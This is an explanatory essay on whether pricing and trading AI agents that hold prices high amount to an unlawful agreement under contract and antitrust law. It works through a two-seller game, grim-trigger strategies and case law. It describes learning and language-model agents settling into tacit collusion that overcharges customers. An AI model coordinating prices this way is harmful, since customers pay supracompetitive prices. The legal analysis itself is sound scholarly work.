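# Inferring Tacit Agreement Among Pricing and Trading AI Agents from Their Conduct

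## Pricing agents, trading agents and the problem of matching prices

A pricing agent is software that sets a seller's prices, and a trading agent is software that chooses which quotes to post or orders to send in a financial market. Both act without a person approving each decision. Airlines, hotels and shops have used pricing algorithms for decades, as the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, notes in *AI and collusion* (2026). Large language models have since put cheap automated pricing within reach of many more firms. Two competitors can now both leave their prices to software, and the two programs can settle on the same high price even though nobody at either firm has spoken to the other.

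Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against price fixing, requires a "contract, combination … or conspiracy". Courts read those words together to require an agreement, as Cross (2021) explains in *Antitrust Law*, a guide for federal judges. If software keeps two firms' prices high but there is no agreement, the firms have not broken section 1, no matter how much their customers overpay.

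Without a meeting or message to cite, anyone who alleges an agreement has to argue from what the agents did. Contract law has long allowed this kind of argument about people's conduct. An agreement implied in fact is a real agreement, shown by conduct and circumstances instead of words. It is much less clear that the argument works when software produced the conduct.

### Three kinds of agent

Most pricing software takes in similar data. The OECD's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition in G7 Jurisdictions* (2025) lists prices, volumes, inventory and customers' responsiveness, which the software combines to forecast demand. Many systems also collect rivals' prices from public websites. The agents differ in how they use the data to set a price.

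Some pricing agents follow a fixed rule. The International Center for Law & Economics, a policy group, gives the example of a rule that raises the price by a set percentage once inventory falls below a set level. A programmer wrote the rule, and anyone who can read the code can work out what it will do. A fixed rule may ignore rivals or refer to them directly ("match the cheapest competitor").

Other agents use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. For a pricing agent, the reward is usually profit. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, divides such an agent into a pricing rule, which assigns a price to each situation the agent can recognise, and a learning algorithm, which revises the rule based on the profit it brings in. The firm chooses the measure of success and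 the type of learner, but the agent sets the price, and the firm's staff may be unable to predict or explain it. The agent experiments a lot early on and later mostly repeats what has worked, because once it has a good rule, a random experiment will probably lose money. If a rival is learning at the same time, the best rule for each agent keeps changing because it depends on the rule the other is using. Harrington points out that two such learners may never settle, and that if they do, they may settle on competitive prices or on high ones.

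A language-model agent uses a large language model to make decisions based on written instructions. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) stress in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the agent's goal comes from a prompt, not a formula, and that part of its memory is text, such as notes on earlier plans. It can therefore state a guess about how a rival will react, and forgo a price cut that would raise profit today because it expects the cut to lower the rival's prices later. The firm also decides what information the model receives and what form its answers take. In one set-up, the model receives every recent price, including the rival's, and gives a single new price each period. In another, it receives a summary and occasionally gives a set of probabilities, from which ordinary software draws the prices.

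Trading agents can work in any of these ways too. A share dealer posts a price at which it will buy and a slightly higher price at which it will sell, and earns the difference, called the spread. A wide spread corresponds to a seller's high price, and narrowing the spread to win orders corresponds to undercutting. The example below is about sellers, but it also describes two dealers if "high" is read as "wide" and "low" as "narrow".

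### Two sellers, two prices

Sellers A and B offer the same product. Every week, each chooses a high or low price before seeing the other's choice. The table gives their profits for the week, with A's first.

| | B prices high | B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **A prices high** | 10, 10 | 2, 15 |
| **A prices low** | 15, 2 | 6, 6 |

Suppose the market opens for only one week. If B prices high, A earns 10 by pricing high and 15 by pricing low. If B prices low, A earns 2 by pricing high and 6 by pricing low. A does better by pricing low in either case, and the same is true of B, so both price low and earn 6. This is the one-period equilibrium, meaning that neither seller can gain by changing only its own price, even though each would earn 10 if both priced high. The high price is supracompetitive, meaning that it is above the price that competition in a single period would produce.

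Suppose the weeks repeat with no known last one, and each seller follows a rule economists call a grim trigger. Each prices high as long as both always have, and prices low forever after any low price. Whether keeping to the rule is profitable depends on how much a seller values later profits. This is measured by the discount factor, d, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of profit next week.

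A seller who keeps to the rule earns 10 every week, which is worth 10 + 10d + 10d² + …, or 10/(1−d). A seller who undercuts gets 15 this week and 6 in every week after, worth 15 + 6d/(1−d). The high price therefore holds when

10/(1−d) ≥ 15 + 6d/(1−d).

Multiplying both sides by (1−d) gives 10 ≥ 15 − 9d, so d must be at least 5/9, or about 0.56. Undercutting earns an extra 5 once, then costs 4 every week after that.

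The threat also has to be believable, and here it is, because once B is going to price low for ever, A can do no better than price low as well. A shorter punishment can work too, but one week of low prices is never enough, because the undercutter gains 5 and loses only 4 a week later. Two weeks are enough if d is above roughly 0.72.

The 5/9 threshold depends on the profits assumed in this example. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, analyse a market in which an undercutter takes every customer for one period and nobody makes any profit afterwards. Their threshold is 1/2 for two sellers and 2/3 for three, because with more sellers each has a smaller share to protect and more to gain by undercutting. These examples also assume identical sellers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that real firms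 use different models, prompts and update schedules. If A and B differ in patience, the high price survives only if the less patient seller meets the 5/9 threshold.

Still, the 5/9 threshold is easy to meet. If d reflects only interest, it corresponds to a rate of 80 percent a week. Reaching the high price is the hard part. Pricing low forever is also an equilibrium at every value of d, and the calculation gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other. Bichler and colleagues call repeated-game theory a theory of existence and not of selection. Experiments are needed to determine which outcome real programs reach.

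Grim trigger is one of a family of reward-punishment strategies, in which a firm responds to a rival's high price with a high price and to a rival's price cut with a period of low prices. Harrington defines collusion as firms' use of such strategies and treats high prices as the result. A government price floor could produce the same prices without collusion.

A strategy of this sort looks different in each kind of agent. In a fixed-rule agent, it is a line of code. A simple reinforcement learner that remembers only last week's prices has four possible situations and two prices to choose from, so it keeps eight estimates of long-run profit. In each situation, it charges the price with the higher estimate. Its "threat" is just that the low price has the higher estimate after any week in which somebody cut their price. In a language-model agent, the strategy may be a sentence in its notes,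 or there may be no readable trace of it.

### One price record, three histories

Suppose A and B both charged the high price every week for a year. At least three different histories could explain that record.

In one case, the two managers agreed by phone to keep prices high, and each set their firm's software to price high as long as the other firm did.

In another case, the managers had no contact. Each bought a learning agent, and after a long period of experiments before the year began, both agents had learned to price high after a week in which both had priced high, and low after any other week.

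In the last case, A's software adds a fixed percentage to the wholesale cost, and B's copies the manufacturer's suggested price. Both calculations happen to produce the high price. Neither program takes the other seller's price as an input, and neither firm has noticed that it is passing up an extra 5 a week.

The last history differs from the other two in how A would have responded if B had cut its price. With the phone call or the learned rule, A would have gone low the week after. With the mark-up program, A would have stayed high and earned 2. Because B never cut its price, the record doesn't show this difference. Harrington traces the courts' trouble with human price-setters to the same gap, since no one can observe the strategy in a manager's head. With software, it may at least be possible to run the program again and give it the price cut that never happened.

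*Algorithmic collusion* (Dorner, 2021) questions whether a low price in reply to a rival's low price counts as punishment, since it may be only the ordinary selfish response. In the two-seller market, a low price is the selfish response, because a seller who considers only the current week prices low whatever happens. But that seller would not have priced high the week before. The sign of a strategy is that a seller both forgoes a gain of 15 by pricing high while its rival does and cuts its price when the rival cuts. The mark-up program forgoes the gain but does not respond to the cut.

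A price cut would not help distinguish the phone call from the learned rule, because the programs would respond the same way in both cases. The cases differ only in how the firms came to match prices.

Price changes are sometimes more informative than a year of flat prices. Suppose both sellers had raised their prices from low to high within days of each other. Harrington offers two explanations for such a pattern. Either a cost that both firms pay went up, or one firm raised its price as an invitation and the other accepted by following. Wholesale cost data can help to decide between these explanations, but can't show whether a manager planned the invitation or a learning agent produced it by accident.

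### Two terms that sound alike

Independent behaviour is conduct a firm would choose however its rivals responded. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, stresses that this is an economic sense of the word, and that firms can behave identically and still be independent, as the two mark-up programs do. Interdependent pricing, which courts call conscious parallelism, takes account of how rivals will respond. A seller that keeps its price up because it expects a cut to start a price war is pricing interdependently, even if it has never communicated with its rivals.

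Coordination means that prices or strategies stay where they are because each party responds to the other's conduct, whether or not there is an agreement. It can result from a phone call between competitors or from a rule that their agents have learned.

Economists use "tacit collusion" to mean coordination on high prices without communication, which is not in itself unlawful under section 1 of the Sherman Act. Section 1 does cover tacit agreement, the legal term for an unspoken agreement. *Tacit Agreement Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act* (Page, 2017) arranges parallel conduct in four steps: independent, interdependent, tacit agreement and express agreement. Only the last two count as agreements under the statute. Tacit collusion falls under interdependent conduct.

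Lawyers also use "tacit collusion" and "tacit agreement" inconsistently. Cross, writing for judges, uses "tacit agreement" for lawful parallel conduct, which reverses Page's usage. He concedes in a note that some courts and commentators use it for the unlawful kind. Page's usage is safer, because the Supreme Court has described section 1 as covering an agreement that is "tacit or express". It is harder to say what must be added to tacit collusion to make it a tacit agreement, and courts have said little about this.

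### Coordination, agreement, attribution

An argument from matching prices to a breach of section 1 runs through three separate questions.

Programs coordinate when prices stay high because each agent responds to the other. The mark-up programs' prices do not stay high for this reason, so the programs are not coordinating.

Two agents that have each learned to punish the other's price cuts are coordinating, but it doesn't follow that they, or anyone else, have agreed to anything.

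Attribution is the legal step that treats a software agent's conduct or state as that of a person or firm. Harrington opens with a case that shows why it needs separate treatment. Two managers each buy a learning program they do not understand, and neither knows that the other has done the same. Profits dip, then climb, and both managers are pleased and keep the software. Even if someone showed that the programs punish each other's price cuts, and argued that this amounts to an understanding between them, attributing that understanding to the managers would take a further argument, because neither knew there was a second program.

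Firms can also agree without their agents coordinating. Suppose the managers did make their phone call, but a bug left both programs pricing low. The firms have agreed, and Cross notes that the agreement alone violates section 1, although a private plaintiff would still have to prove harm.

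## How contract law infers an agreement from conduct

The usual American definition of an agreement implied in fact comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. United States* (1923). A railroad had built a barracks for soldiers and wanted the government to pay, although nobody had promised that it would. The railroad had to argue from what each side did, as would a plaintiff claiming that two pricing agents with matching prices had an agreement.

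### The barracks at Locust Point

The railroad owned eight piers at Locust Point, in Baltimore. In October 1917 it leased one of them to the government at the request of Colonel Kimball, who ran the army's supply depot there. After a fire destroyed or damaged two of the other piers, Kimball and the railroad's president each asked the Secretary of War for a guard. Two companies of the National Guard arrived. They slept in a wrecking train that the railroad lent them, then in tents after the railroad moved the train away.

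The winter was very cold. Most of the soldiers were from Baltimore, and their relatives complained to the railroad. Kimball told the railroad's agent several times that the men should have better quarters. When the agent suggested fitting up an unused shed, Kimball agreed that it would be a fine thing to make the men comfortable, but he did not ask for the work. A draftsman from the railroad showed plans to the troops' commanding officer, who suggested what facilities they would need but did not approve anything. The railroad finished the barracks in late December, and soldiers lived there until May 1919. Nobody mentioned money until more than a week after the work was complete, when the draftsman told the officer that the government ought to reimburse him for some of his trouble.

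The Dent Act of 1919 let businesses recover wartime spending made in reliance on an "agreement, express or implied", even if the agreement lacked the proper form. The railroad sued under the Act and lost for two reasons.

One was that Kimball had no authority. An officer could bind the government only within his powers, and the trial court had found that no official at Locust Point had the power to order a barracks. The Dent Act excused defects in paperwork, but it did not give officers powers they had lacked.

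The other reason was that there had been no meeting of minds. Justice Sanford, writing for the Court, described an agreement implied in fact as a real agreement, which a court infers from the parties' conduct when it shows, "in the light of the surrounding circumstances, their tacit understanding". A court will not draw the inference without "some intelligible conduct, act or sign". Kimball had welcomed the barracks, but he had neither ordered it nor suggested that the government would pay. The railroad never hinted that it would send a bill, and nothing in the findings showed that it expected payment. It also had its own reason to build, since the soldiers were guarding its property as well as the government's.

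Sanford listed other situations in which courts refuse to infer a promise to pay, including favours, work by someone who had no reason to expect payment, and transactions for which the circumstances suggest a "more probable" explanation than a promise. Even pressure from the other side may not be enough to imply a promise. Three weeks earlier, in *Baltimore & Ohio R. Co. v. United States* (1923), the Court had rejected the same railroad's claim over a branch line to an ordnance depot. Army officers had insisted on speed, but the railroad had decided for itself to spend more and had given no notice of the expense.

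### Real agreements and fictional ones

Sanford distinguished between agreements inferred from conduct and agreements implied in law. In the latter, a court pretends that someone promised to do what the law already requires, such as repaying money obtained by fraud, even if no one agreed to anything.

The phrase "intelligible conduct, act or sign" comes from *Woods v. Ayres* (1878), which the Michigan Supreme Court decided on this distinction. A Michigan statute let anyone whose logs were stuck behind a jam clear it and charge the owner of the logs that caused it. One firm wanted to set off such a charge against a debt, which it could do only if the charge arose from a judgment or a contract, express or implied. The court refused because the log owner owed the charge whether or not he wanted the help, so it came from the statute and not from a contract.

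Fairness doesn't turn a contract implied in law into one implied in fact. In *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), the government had compelled a company, under threat of fines, to make Agent Orange to its specifications, and it knew more than the company about the hazards. The U.S. Supreme Court still would not infer a promise to cover the company's losses to third parties. The distinction still matters in ordinary disputes. *Funny Money* (2024), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes an appeal court's decision to reinstate a claim that the U.S. Mint had impliedly agreed to pay for damaged coins, and stresses that the court's jurisdiction depended on pleading the contract as implied in fact.

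A legislature could likewise make firms pay whenever their pricing agents hold prices up. That duty would be like the log owner's, and it would not be evidence of the agreement that section 1 requires.

### Assent without a matching state of mind

Modern contract law mostly judges whether there was a "meeting of minds" by the parties' outward behaviour rather than their private thoughts, an approach lawyers call the objective theory of assent. Open Casebook's *Assent*, a set of teaching materials, illustrates it with *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case. Over drinks, Zehmer wrote out an agreement to sell his farm to Lucy for $50,000, and he and his wife signed it. He later said that it was a joke. The court enforced the sale because Lucy had reasonably taken the agreement seriously, whatever Zehmer privately intended.

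The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American case law that courts often follow, applies the same approach to conduct. Under section 19, a person can show assent by words, by other acts or by failing to act. Conduct counts as showing assent only if the person intends to engage in it and knows, or has reason to know, that the other party may infer assent from it. Conduct that meets both conditions can show assent even if the person does not in fact assent.

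O'Gorman (2014), in *Contract Law and the Hand Formula*, points out that under the Restatement a party can have reason to know that the other party will infer agreement even if the probability of that is below 50 percent, provided it is substantial enough. The Restatement gives little guidance on what is enough. O'Gorman proposes using negligence law's Hand formula, which compares the burden of a precaution with the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. On that approach, a party who could easily prevent a misunderstanding would have reason to know about it even if it was fairly unlikely.

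Under the objective theory, contract law doesn't require inner assent even from people, so software's lack of a mind doesn't by itself rule out an agreement between pricing agents. But section 19 still requires someone who intends the conduct and has reason to know that the other party may infer assent from it. Whether that can be the software, the firm or a manager is a separate question.

The theory also needs care when applied to price fixing, because it protects people like Lucy, who had brought in his brother as a partner and hired a lawyer by the time Zehmer wrote to back out. In a price-fixing case, neither seller is asking a court to protect its reliance on the other. A customer or the government brings the complaint, and what matters is how each seller's conduct appeared to its rival.

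### A wall and a tugboat

A court can infer agreement from silence when the circumstances call for an answer. In *Day v. Caton* (Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, 1876), Day built a brick wall on the boundary between two Boston lots, half of it on Caton's vacant land. Caton later used the wall. Day said Caton had expressly agreed to pay for half, and Caton said they had never discussed it.

The trial judge told the jury that Caton's knowledge of the wall and his use of it did not by themselves imply a promise. But the jury could infer one if Day had built the wall expecting payment, and Caton had reason to know this and let him continue without objecting. The jury found for Day, and the higher court upheld the verdict.

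The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court illustrated this with a labourer in a field. An owner who sees the labourer working day after day, knows that he expects pay, and could easily tell him to stop may have agreed to pay him. A court might not infer that agreement if the owner heard about the work only once, in passing, or would have found it very hard to object.

In the Canadian case *St John Tug*, a tugboat owner kept a tug on standby for a customer and sent monthly invoices at a daily rate. The customer neither gave up the tug nor complained about the charge, and the court held that it had accepted the terms by letting the arrangement continue.

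Both cases contain evidence of notice that the barracks case lacked: Caton had reason to know that Day expected money, and the tug's customer had the invoices. Neither decision rests on how long the conduct lasted. In *Harley v. United States* (1905), a government employee let his bureau use his patented device for many years and never asked for royalties. The U.S. Supreme Court found no contract to pay them.

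### The English test

English courts require more. In *The Aramis* (1988), cargo went missing on a voyage from Argentina to Rotterdam. The buyers of two parcels of linseed feed held bills of lading, documents that entitled them to collect the goods from the ship. According to *More Points on the Brandt v. Liverpool Contract*, a note on the trial decision, the ship delivered nothing against the bill for 204 tonnes and only 11.5 tonnes against the bill for 255. The buyers had made no contract with the shipowners, so they argued that presenting the bills and seeking delivery had created one. The trial judge agreed, but the Court of Appeal did not.

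Lord Justice Bingham held in *The Aramis* that a court should imply a contract from conduct only where necessary. The claim fails if the parties "would or might have acted exactly as they did" without a contract. For example, a buyer who holds a bill of lading would present it, and a ship that already owes delivery to somebody would hand over the cargo, whether or not they had a contract with each other.

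The word "might" makes this test stricter than the American rule. In the barracks case, an innocent explanation defeats the inference if it is more probable than a promise, while in *The Aramis* it only has to be possible. Day's claim over the wall could well fail the English test, because a man building a house needs a side wall whether or not the neighbour pays for half.

The Court of Appeal confirmed in *Baird Textile Holdings Ltd v Marks & Spencer Plc* (2001) that the test applies well beyond shipping. Baird had supplied clothes to Marks & Spencer for thirty years when the retailer ended the relationship without warning. Baird claimed an implied contract that required reasonable notice, which it put at three years or more. It had good evidence of a shared expectation, since the retailer's former chairman said everyone understood that a major supplier would stay a supplier unless it performed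 badly. But Baird itself argued that Marks & Spencer had deliberately avoided an express contract to keep its flexibility, and no court could work out how many garments the supposed contract required, or at what prices. The contract claim failed, which shows that two firms can rely on each other for decades, each knowing that the other does, without having a contract.

### Six elements applied to two pricing agents

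Courts do not share a single checklist. For contracts with the U.S. government, *Hanlin v. U.S.* lists mutual intent, consideration (something given in exchange), an unambiguous offer and acceptance, and actual authority. An express contract has the same requirements, and only the kind of evidence differs. The table regroups the requirements from the cases and the Restatement to fit software. It applies them to sellers A and B, whose learning agents have both charged the high price for a year, while the managers had no contact and neither knew what software the other used.

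| Element | Two learning agents after a year at the high price |
|---|---|
| Intended conduct | Met for the prices, doubtful for the strategy |
| A sign the other can read | Doubtful |
| Reason to know the other may read it as assent | Unmet |
| Definite terms | Met with two prices, doubtful in a real market |
| Authority | Doubtful |
| Conduct unexplained without agreement | Unmet |

The table leaves out one English requirement, an intention to create legal relations. Firms that fix prices know that no court will enforce the deal, so the requirement would excuse every cartel. American contract law doesn't impose it. Under Section 21 of the Restatement (reproduced in Davis 2017, *Contracts in United States Common Law*), a promise can bind without any intention that it be legally binding. If there were a bargain, consideration would be easy to find, since each seller would give up price cuts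 in return for the other doing the same.

**Intended conduct.** Each firm chose to charge whatever price its software set, so it intended those prices in the way a shop intends the prices its staff put on the shelves. But neither firm's manager intended the software's rule of meeting a price cut with a cut. That rule is what makes the prices look like part of an understanding, so it matters whether a court treats the prices or the rule as the conduct.

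The prices are public, and each agent takes in the other's price every week, so a price can serve as a sign between them. But a high price alone is weak evidence of agreement, because the mark-up program could post the same price. Samuel Williston's treatise on contracts explains, in *Mutual Assent Is Expressed Ordinarily By An Offer And An Acceptance*, that two people who each express willingness to make the same bargain have no contract unless one speaks with reference to the other. If a stranger asks A whether he would sell B his horse for $100, and separately asks B whether he would buy it at that price, two answers of "yes" do not make a sale.

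The learning agents do better than the horse traders in one way, because each agent's rule takes the other's price as an input. But that reference to the other's price is inside the rule, and a year of unbroken high prices doesn't show it. The earlier months of experiment are better evidence, since the agents were cutting prices and responding to each other's cuts.

A rival who has seen a seller's full price history learns only what that seller tends to do. Under section 2 of the Restatement, a promise is a display of intention that justifies the other person in understanding that a commitment has been made. If a man walks his dog past the same house at eight every morning, the neighbours can predict that he will do it tomorrow, but they have no complaint if he doesn't. It's hard to see what in a price series would justify a rival in understanding that the seller had made a commitment.

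Section 19's "reason to know" requirement is a low bar, because the other party need only be one who "may" infer assent. The managers still do not meet it on these facts, because neither knows that there is a second learning agent or that their own agent punishes price cuts. B's agent also does not infer that A has assented to anything. If it is the simple learner, none of its eight profit estimates is about assent.

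This could change if A's manager found out how the two programs respond to each other and left the software running. The manager would then be more like Caton watching the wall go up. The comparison is imperfect, because Caton could have told Day to stop, while a manager who calls a competitor to discuss prices risks breaking antitrust law. The manager could still object by changing the software.

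**Definite terms.** Under section 33 of the Restatement, terms are certain enough if a court can use them to identify a breach and choose a remedy. "Price high as long as the other does" easily meets this test when there are only two prices. It is much clearer than anything Baird could offer, and anyone with access to the program can check what it treats as a breach. With thousands of products and changing costs, two agents may hold some prices up and compete on others, and the terms become hard to state. It matters less that the sellers struck no bargain at any particular moment, because section 22 allows for assent even when nobody can identify the offer, the acceptance or the time of formation. That fits two programs that drifted into a pattern over many weeks.

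The firms authorised their agents to set prices but not to make deals with competitors, just as the army authorised Kimball to run a depot but not to order barracks. The government gets special protection here, however. A private firm can sometimes be bound by an employee who only appears to have authority, and a plaintiff could also argue that setting prices is what the firm authorised. But a pricing agent is not an employee or any other legal person, so the ordinary rules of agency do not fit it neatly.

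**Conduct unexplained without agreement.** This element is the biggest obstacle to inferring a contract. Once both agents follow a rule like the grim trigger, a patient enough seller keeps its price high out of self-interest, without needing a promise from the other. The sellers would therefore have acted the same way without an agreement, and under *The Aramis* the claim fails if they even might have.

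An American court would compare probabilities, so it would matter how often learning agents reach high prices by themselves. If they do so regularly, learning is the more likely explanation for a year of matching prices, but if they almost never do, the matching suggests an agreement.

The move up to the high price also has an innocent explanation. A seller that raises its price while its rival stays low earns 2 that week instead of 6. Between human managers, that sacrifice might be a sign of agreement, since it makes little sense unless the seller expects its rival to follow. But a learning agent experiments at random, and some of its experiments reduce its earnings.

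The test also misses real agreements, since a phone call between the managers could have led to the same year of prices. A price record that fails this element can't prove an agreement, but there may still have been one. Antitrust courts have the same problem, though they apply their own standard of proof.

### What could give the agents' conduct a meaning

In every case where conduct was enough to form an agreement, the parties could tell from the circumstances what it meant. Williston writes in *Assent May Be Expressed By Acts* that acts have the meaning a reasonable person present would give them in those circumstances. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Tyler v. Burrington* (1876) gives the example of a family that takes in an unrelated child with no express contract. Only the circumstances can show whether the child is a visitor or a servant who should receive wages. Past dealings can also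 show what conduct means. Under section 69 of the Restatement, which also appears in Davis, silence can amount to acceptance if previous dealings make it reasonable to expect the person to speak up. Trade custom can have the same effect when both sides know it.

Two pricing agents have something like past dealings in the price cuts and responses of their learning period. A course of dealing between people gives each of them a basis for expecting something of the other, but the agents' history survives mainly as adjusted numbers in two separate programs, which their managers may never have looked at.

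A language-model agent might leave better evidence, such as the sentence "keep the price up while the competitor does" in its notes. That would help to show what one side was trying to do, but the competitor can't read the notes. This works against the plaintiff under the objective theory, because a secret willingness to cooperate cannot supply assent, just as Zehmer's secret joke could not undo his.

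Industry custom is another candidate. If every seller in a market knew that its rivals' software responded to high prices with high prices, a price rise could come to serve as an invitation to raise prices too. Firms would have to know a good deal about each other's agents, and that knowledge would have to be mutual, so a manager's belief that "everyone uses these tools now" would not be enough.

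The relationship between competing sellers also counts against inferring an agreement. Day and Caton were neighbours who shared a wall, and the tug's customer was using the tug. The court in *Woods v. Ayres* required this kind of connection before finding a contract. Competing sellers do not transact with each other, and their customers are entitled to assume they are rivals.

The contract cases, however, would give too much weight to competing sellers' silence. The railroad's silence about money hurt its claim because a builder who expects payment has every reason to ask for it and can easily do so. Competitors who want to keep prices high have a strong reason not to say so, because saying it would be evidence of an offence. We would expect them to be silent whether or not they had an understanding, so their silence should count much less against a plaintiff than the railroad's silence did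 against the railroad.

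## How antitrust law separates agreement from interdependent pricing

Antitrust courts describe an agreement in the language of contract law. In *American Tobacco* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court looked for "a common design and understanding, or a meeting of minds". As in the barracks case, a court can infer this from conduct and circumstances.

Antitrust law drops two of contract law's requirements for an agreement. The sellers don't have to give each other anything in exchange (consideration), and the agreement doesn't have to be enforceable, since no court would order a seller to keep to a cartel's price.

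Price-fixing agreements are hard to tell apart from interdependent pricing because no court will enforce them. Unlike a binding contract, which makes whoever breaks it liable for damages, a price-fixing agreement leaves the parties' incentives unchanged and affects only what each expects the other to do. If sellers A and B agree by phone to price high, each can still earn 15 the next day by undercutting the other, and only the prospect of low prices afterwards deters them. The same prospect can keep prices high between sellers who have never spoken.

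### From *Interstate Circuit* to *Text Messaging*

In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), two affiliated cinema chains in Texas wrote to eight film distributors, demanding that they make cheaper cinemas, which showed films after the chains did, charge at least 25 cents and stop showing double bills. Each copy listed all eight distributors as addressees. The distributors imposed restrictions of this kind, and at trial they didn't call as witnesses the executives who had negotiated with the chains.

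The Supreme Court upheld the trial court's finding that the distributors had agreed with each other. It then added that the government had not needed to prove an explicit agreement, a point Zheng (2019) emphasises in *A Knowledge Theory of Tacit Agreement*. The Court considered it enough that each distributor knew that the chains had invited joint action and that the plan depended on the others, and took part.

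In *American Tobacco*, the evidence was mostly conduct. The three big cigarette makers refused to buy leaf at new tobacco markets unless all three were there. They charged identical list prices for years and sold some brands at a loss to drive out cheaper competitors before raising prices again. In June 1931, during the Depression, Reynolds raised the price of its leading brand, and the other two matched it the same day. The Court upheld the convictions and said a jury could find a conspiracy in "a course of dealings".

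Scholars differ on what *American Tobacco* still stands for. Zheng thinks the schemes were too elaborate to have arisen without an explicit agreement. Page thinks a modern court would treat the identical price changes as mere interdependence. These views are compatible, because a refusal to buy unless one's rivals are present is much harder to explain without an agreement than a matched price is. In *Theatre Enterprises* (1954), the Court said it had never treated parallel behaviour as conclusive proof of agreement.

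The Court tightened the standard of proof in two cases that did not involve rivals matching high prices. In *Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto had cut off Spray-Rite, a discount distributor of its herbicides, after other distributors complained about Spray-Rite's prices. The Court held that cutting off a distributor after complaints doesn't prove an agreement, because a manufacturer has its own reasons to listen to its distributors. The plaintiff also needs evidence that tends to exclude the possibility of independent action. Spray-Rite had such evidence, because Monsanto had pressed other discounters to keep to its suggested prices and one had said it would.

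In *Matsushita* (1986), American television makers accused Japanese rivals of conspiring for two decades to sell at artificially low prices in the United States. The Court doubted that firms would accept losses for so long with little prospect of recovering them. It held that conduct as consistent with lawful competition as with conspiracy cannot by itself support an inference of conspiracy, partly because mistaken inferences could deter the price cuts that antitrust law is supposed to encourage. This concern has less force when the suspicious conduct is a series of matching price rises.

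*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) applied similar caution to the complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. Customers alleged that the regional phone companies had all obstructed new competitors and stayed out of each other's territories. The Court thought each company could have done this without an agreement, since a former monopolist might well stay in its own territory and expect its neighbours to do the same. Plaintiffs now have to allege facts that suggest an agreement before they can demand the other side's documents, which may contain the only direct evidence of one.

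*Twombly* also left the meaning of "tacit agreement" unclear. The opinion includes tacit agreements under section 1, but also requires the complaint to suggest a "preceding agreement". Page points out that an agreement rivals form partly through their conduct can't precede that conduct. One trial judge decided that the reference to tacit agreement was a mistake, but the First Circuit, a federal appeal court, held in *White v. R.M. Packer* (2011) that section 1 does cover tacit agreements. The defendants, petrol stations on Martha's Vineyard, still won because the evidence showed only that they took account of each other's posted prices.

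In *Text Messaging* (2015), customers got past the complaint stage but lost before trial. Four carriers handled about 90 percent of American text messages, and they had raised the price per message while their costs were falling. A T-Mobile executive had called one price rise "colusive" in an email. Judge Richard Posner, writing for the Seventh Circuit, found nothing in the emails to suggest that their author believed the carriers had conspired. He reasoned that having few competitors makes it easier both to fix prices and to follow a leader's price without any agreement. He wrote that express collusion is illegal and tacit collusion is not, which leaves no obvious place for tacit agreement.

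### Thirty-one price announcements

Valspar, a paint company, bought large amounts of titanium dioxide, a white pigment sold by a handful of firms. DuPont, the largest American supplier, joined a trade association in 2002 and soon afterwards announced a price increase. Three other suppliers matched it within two weeks. Over the next twelve years, the suppliers announced 31 parallel increases, while Valspar could find only three earlier ones. Valspar calculated that it had overpaid by $176 million on purchases of $1.27 billion.

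Two trial courts reached opposite conclusions on nearly the same evidence. A Maryland judge refused to end a class action against the suppliers, and the remaining defendants settled. A Delaware judge ruled for DuPont without a trial, and the Third Circuit upheld that ruling by two votes to one.

In *Valspar Corporation v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours and Company* (2017), DuPont did not claim that the 31 price increases were unrelated. Judge Hardiman, writing for the majority, held that it didn't have to, because suppliers in such a market will naturally respond to each other. Valspar had to show that the pricing was so unusual that no reasonable firm would have priced that way without an advance agreement.

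The supply contracts helped explain why suppliers matched each other's announcements. They required suppliers to give customers notice of an increase, so a supplier that didn't match a rival's announcement lost the chance to negotiate a higher price during that period. A supplier that did match could still back out if somebody undercut it. Matching therefore carried little risk and might be profitable. Even after the announcements, Valspar avoided the increase, or even negotiated a decrease, a third of the time.

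The suppliers' internal emails are harder to dismiss. In one, a DuPont employee proposed an announcement to test whether competitors were receiving and understanding DuPont's "price increase messages". If they didn't follow, DuPont would learn "how well we've trained them". Hardiman counted the email against Valspar, because firms that had already agreed would not need to test each other.

That is a good argument that there was no earlier explicit agreement. It's much weaker against a tacit one, which rivals might form by sending messages through prices and watching the replies. Hardiman accepts in a footnote that tacit agreements are illegal, but says economic evidence alone cannot prove one in a market with few sellers. The Third Circuit therefore recognises tacit agreements but refuses to infer them from the kind of evidence they would be most likely to leave.

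The dissenting judge would have let a jury decide. According to Shearman & Sterling's note *United States Court Of Appeals For The Third Circuit Affirms Summary Judgement*, he relied heavily on the number of price increases and on the theory that suppliers announced them hoping others would follow. The majority's approach is not unusual, though. Wolters Kluwer's *Third Circuit sets out specialized standard for summary judgment in antitrust cases* compares it with a Chicago case in which paper companies won despite 15 announced price increases and numerous supply cuts in six and a half years.

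Pricing agents could match each other's prices thousands of times in a month. Under the majority's reasoning, those matches would add little evidence of agreement if the same lawful explanation covered them all.

### Evidence that fits both explanations

A plus factor is evidence beyond parallel conduct that makes an agreement more likely than interdependent pricing. The Third Circuit's non-exhaustive list includes a motive to fix prices, action against a firm's own interest, and evidence of a traditional conspiracy, such as rivals exchanging assurances. In a market with few sellers, the court gives little weight to the first two, because they mostly show that the sellers are interdependent.

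To assess motive, courts look for a market with few sellers, a standard product, visible prices and high barriers to entry. These features make a cartel more profitable and make it easier for members to detect cheating. But they also help sellers keep prices high without an agreement, because each can see a rival's price cut and respond quickly.

Evidence that a market is concentrated and transparent helps to show that sellers coordinate, but not that they have agreed. Suppose a court initially thinks interdependent pricing is four times as likely as an agreement, then learns that the market has these features. If 90 percent of cartels operate in such markets, and so do 90 percent of the groups of sellers that coordinate without an agreement, the odds are still four to one. The evidence does help to rule out a third explanation, that the sellers were paying no attention to each other.

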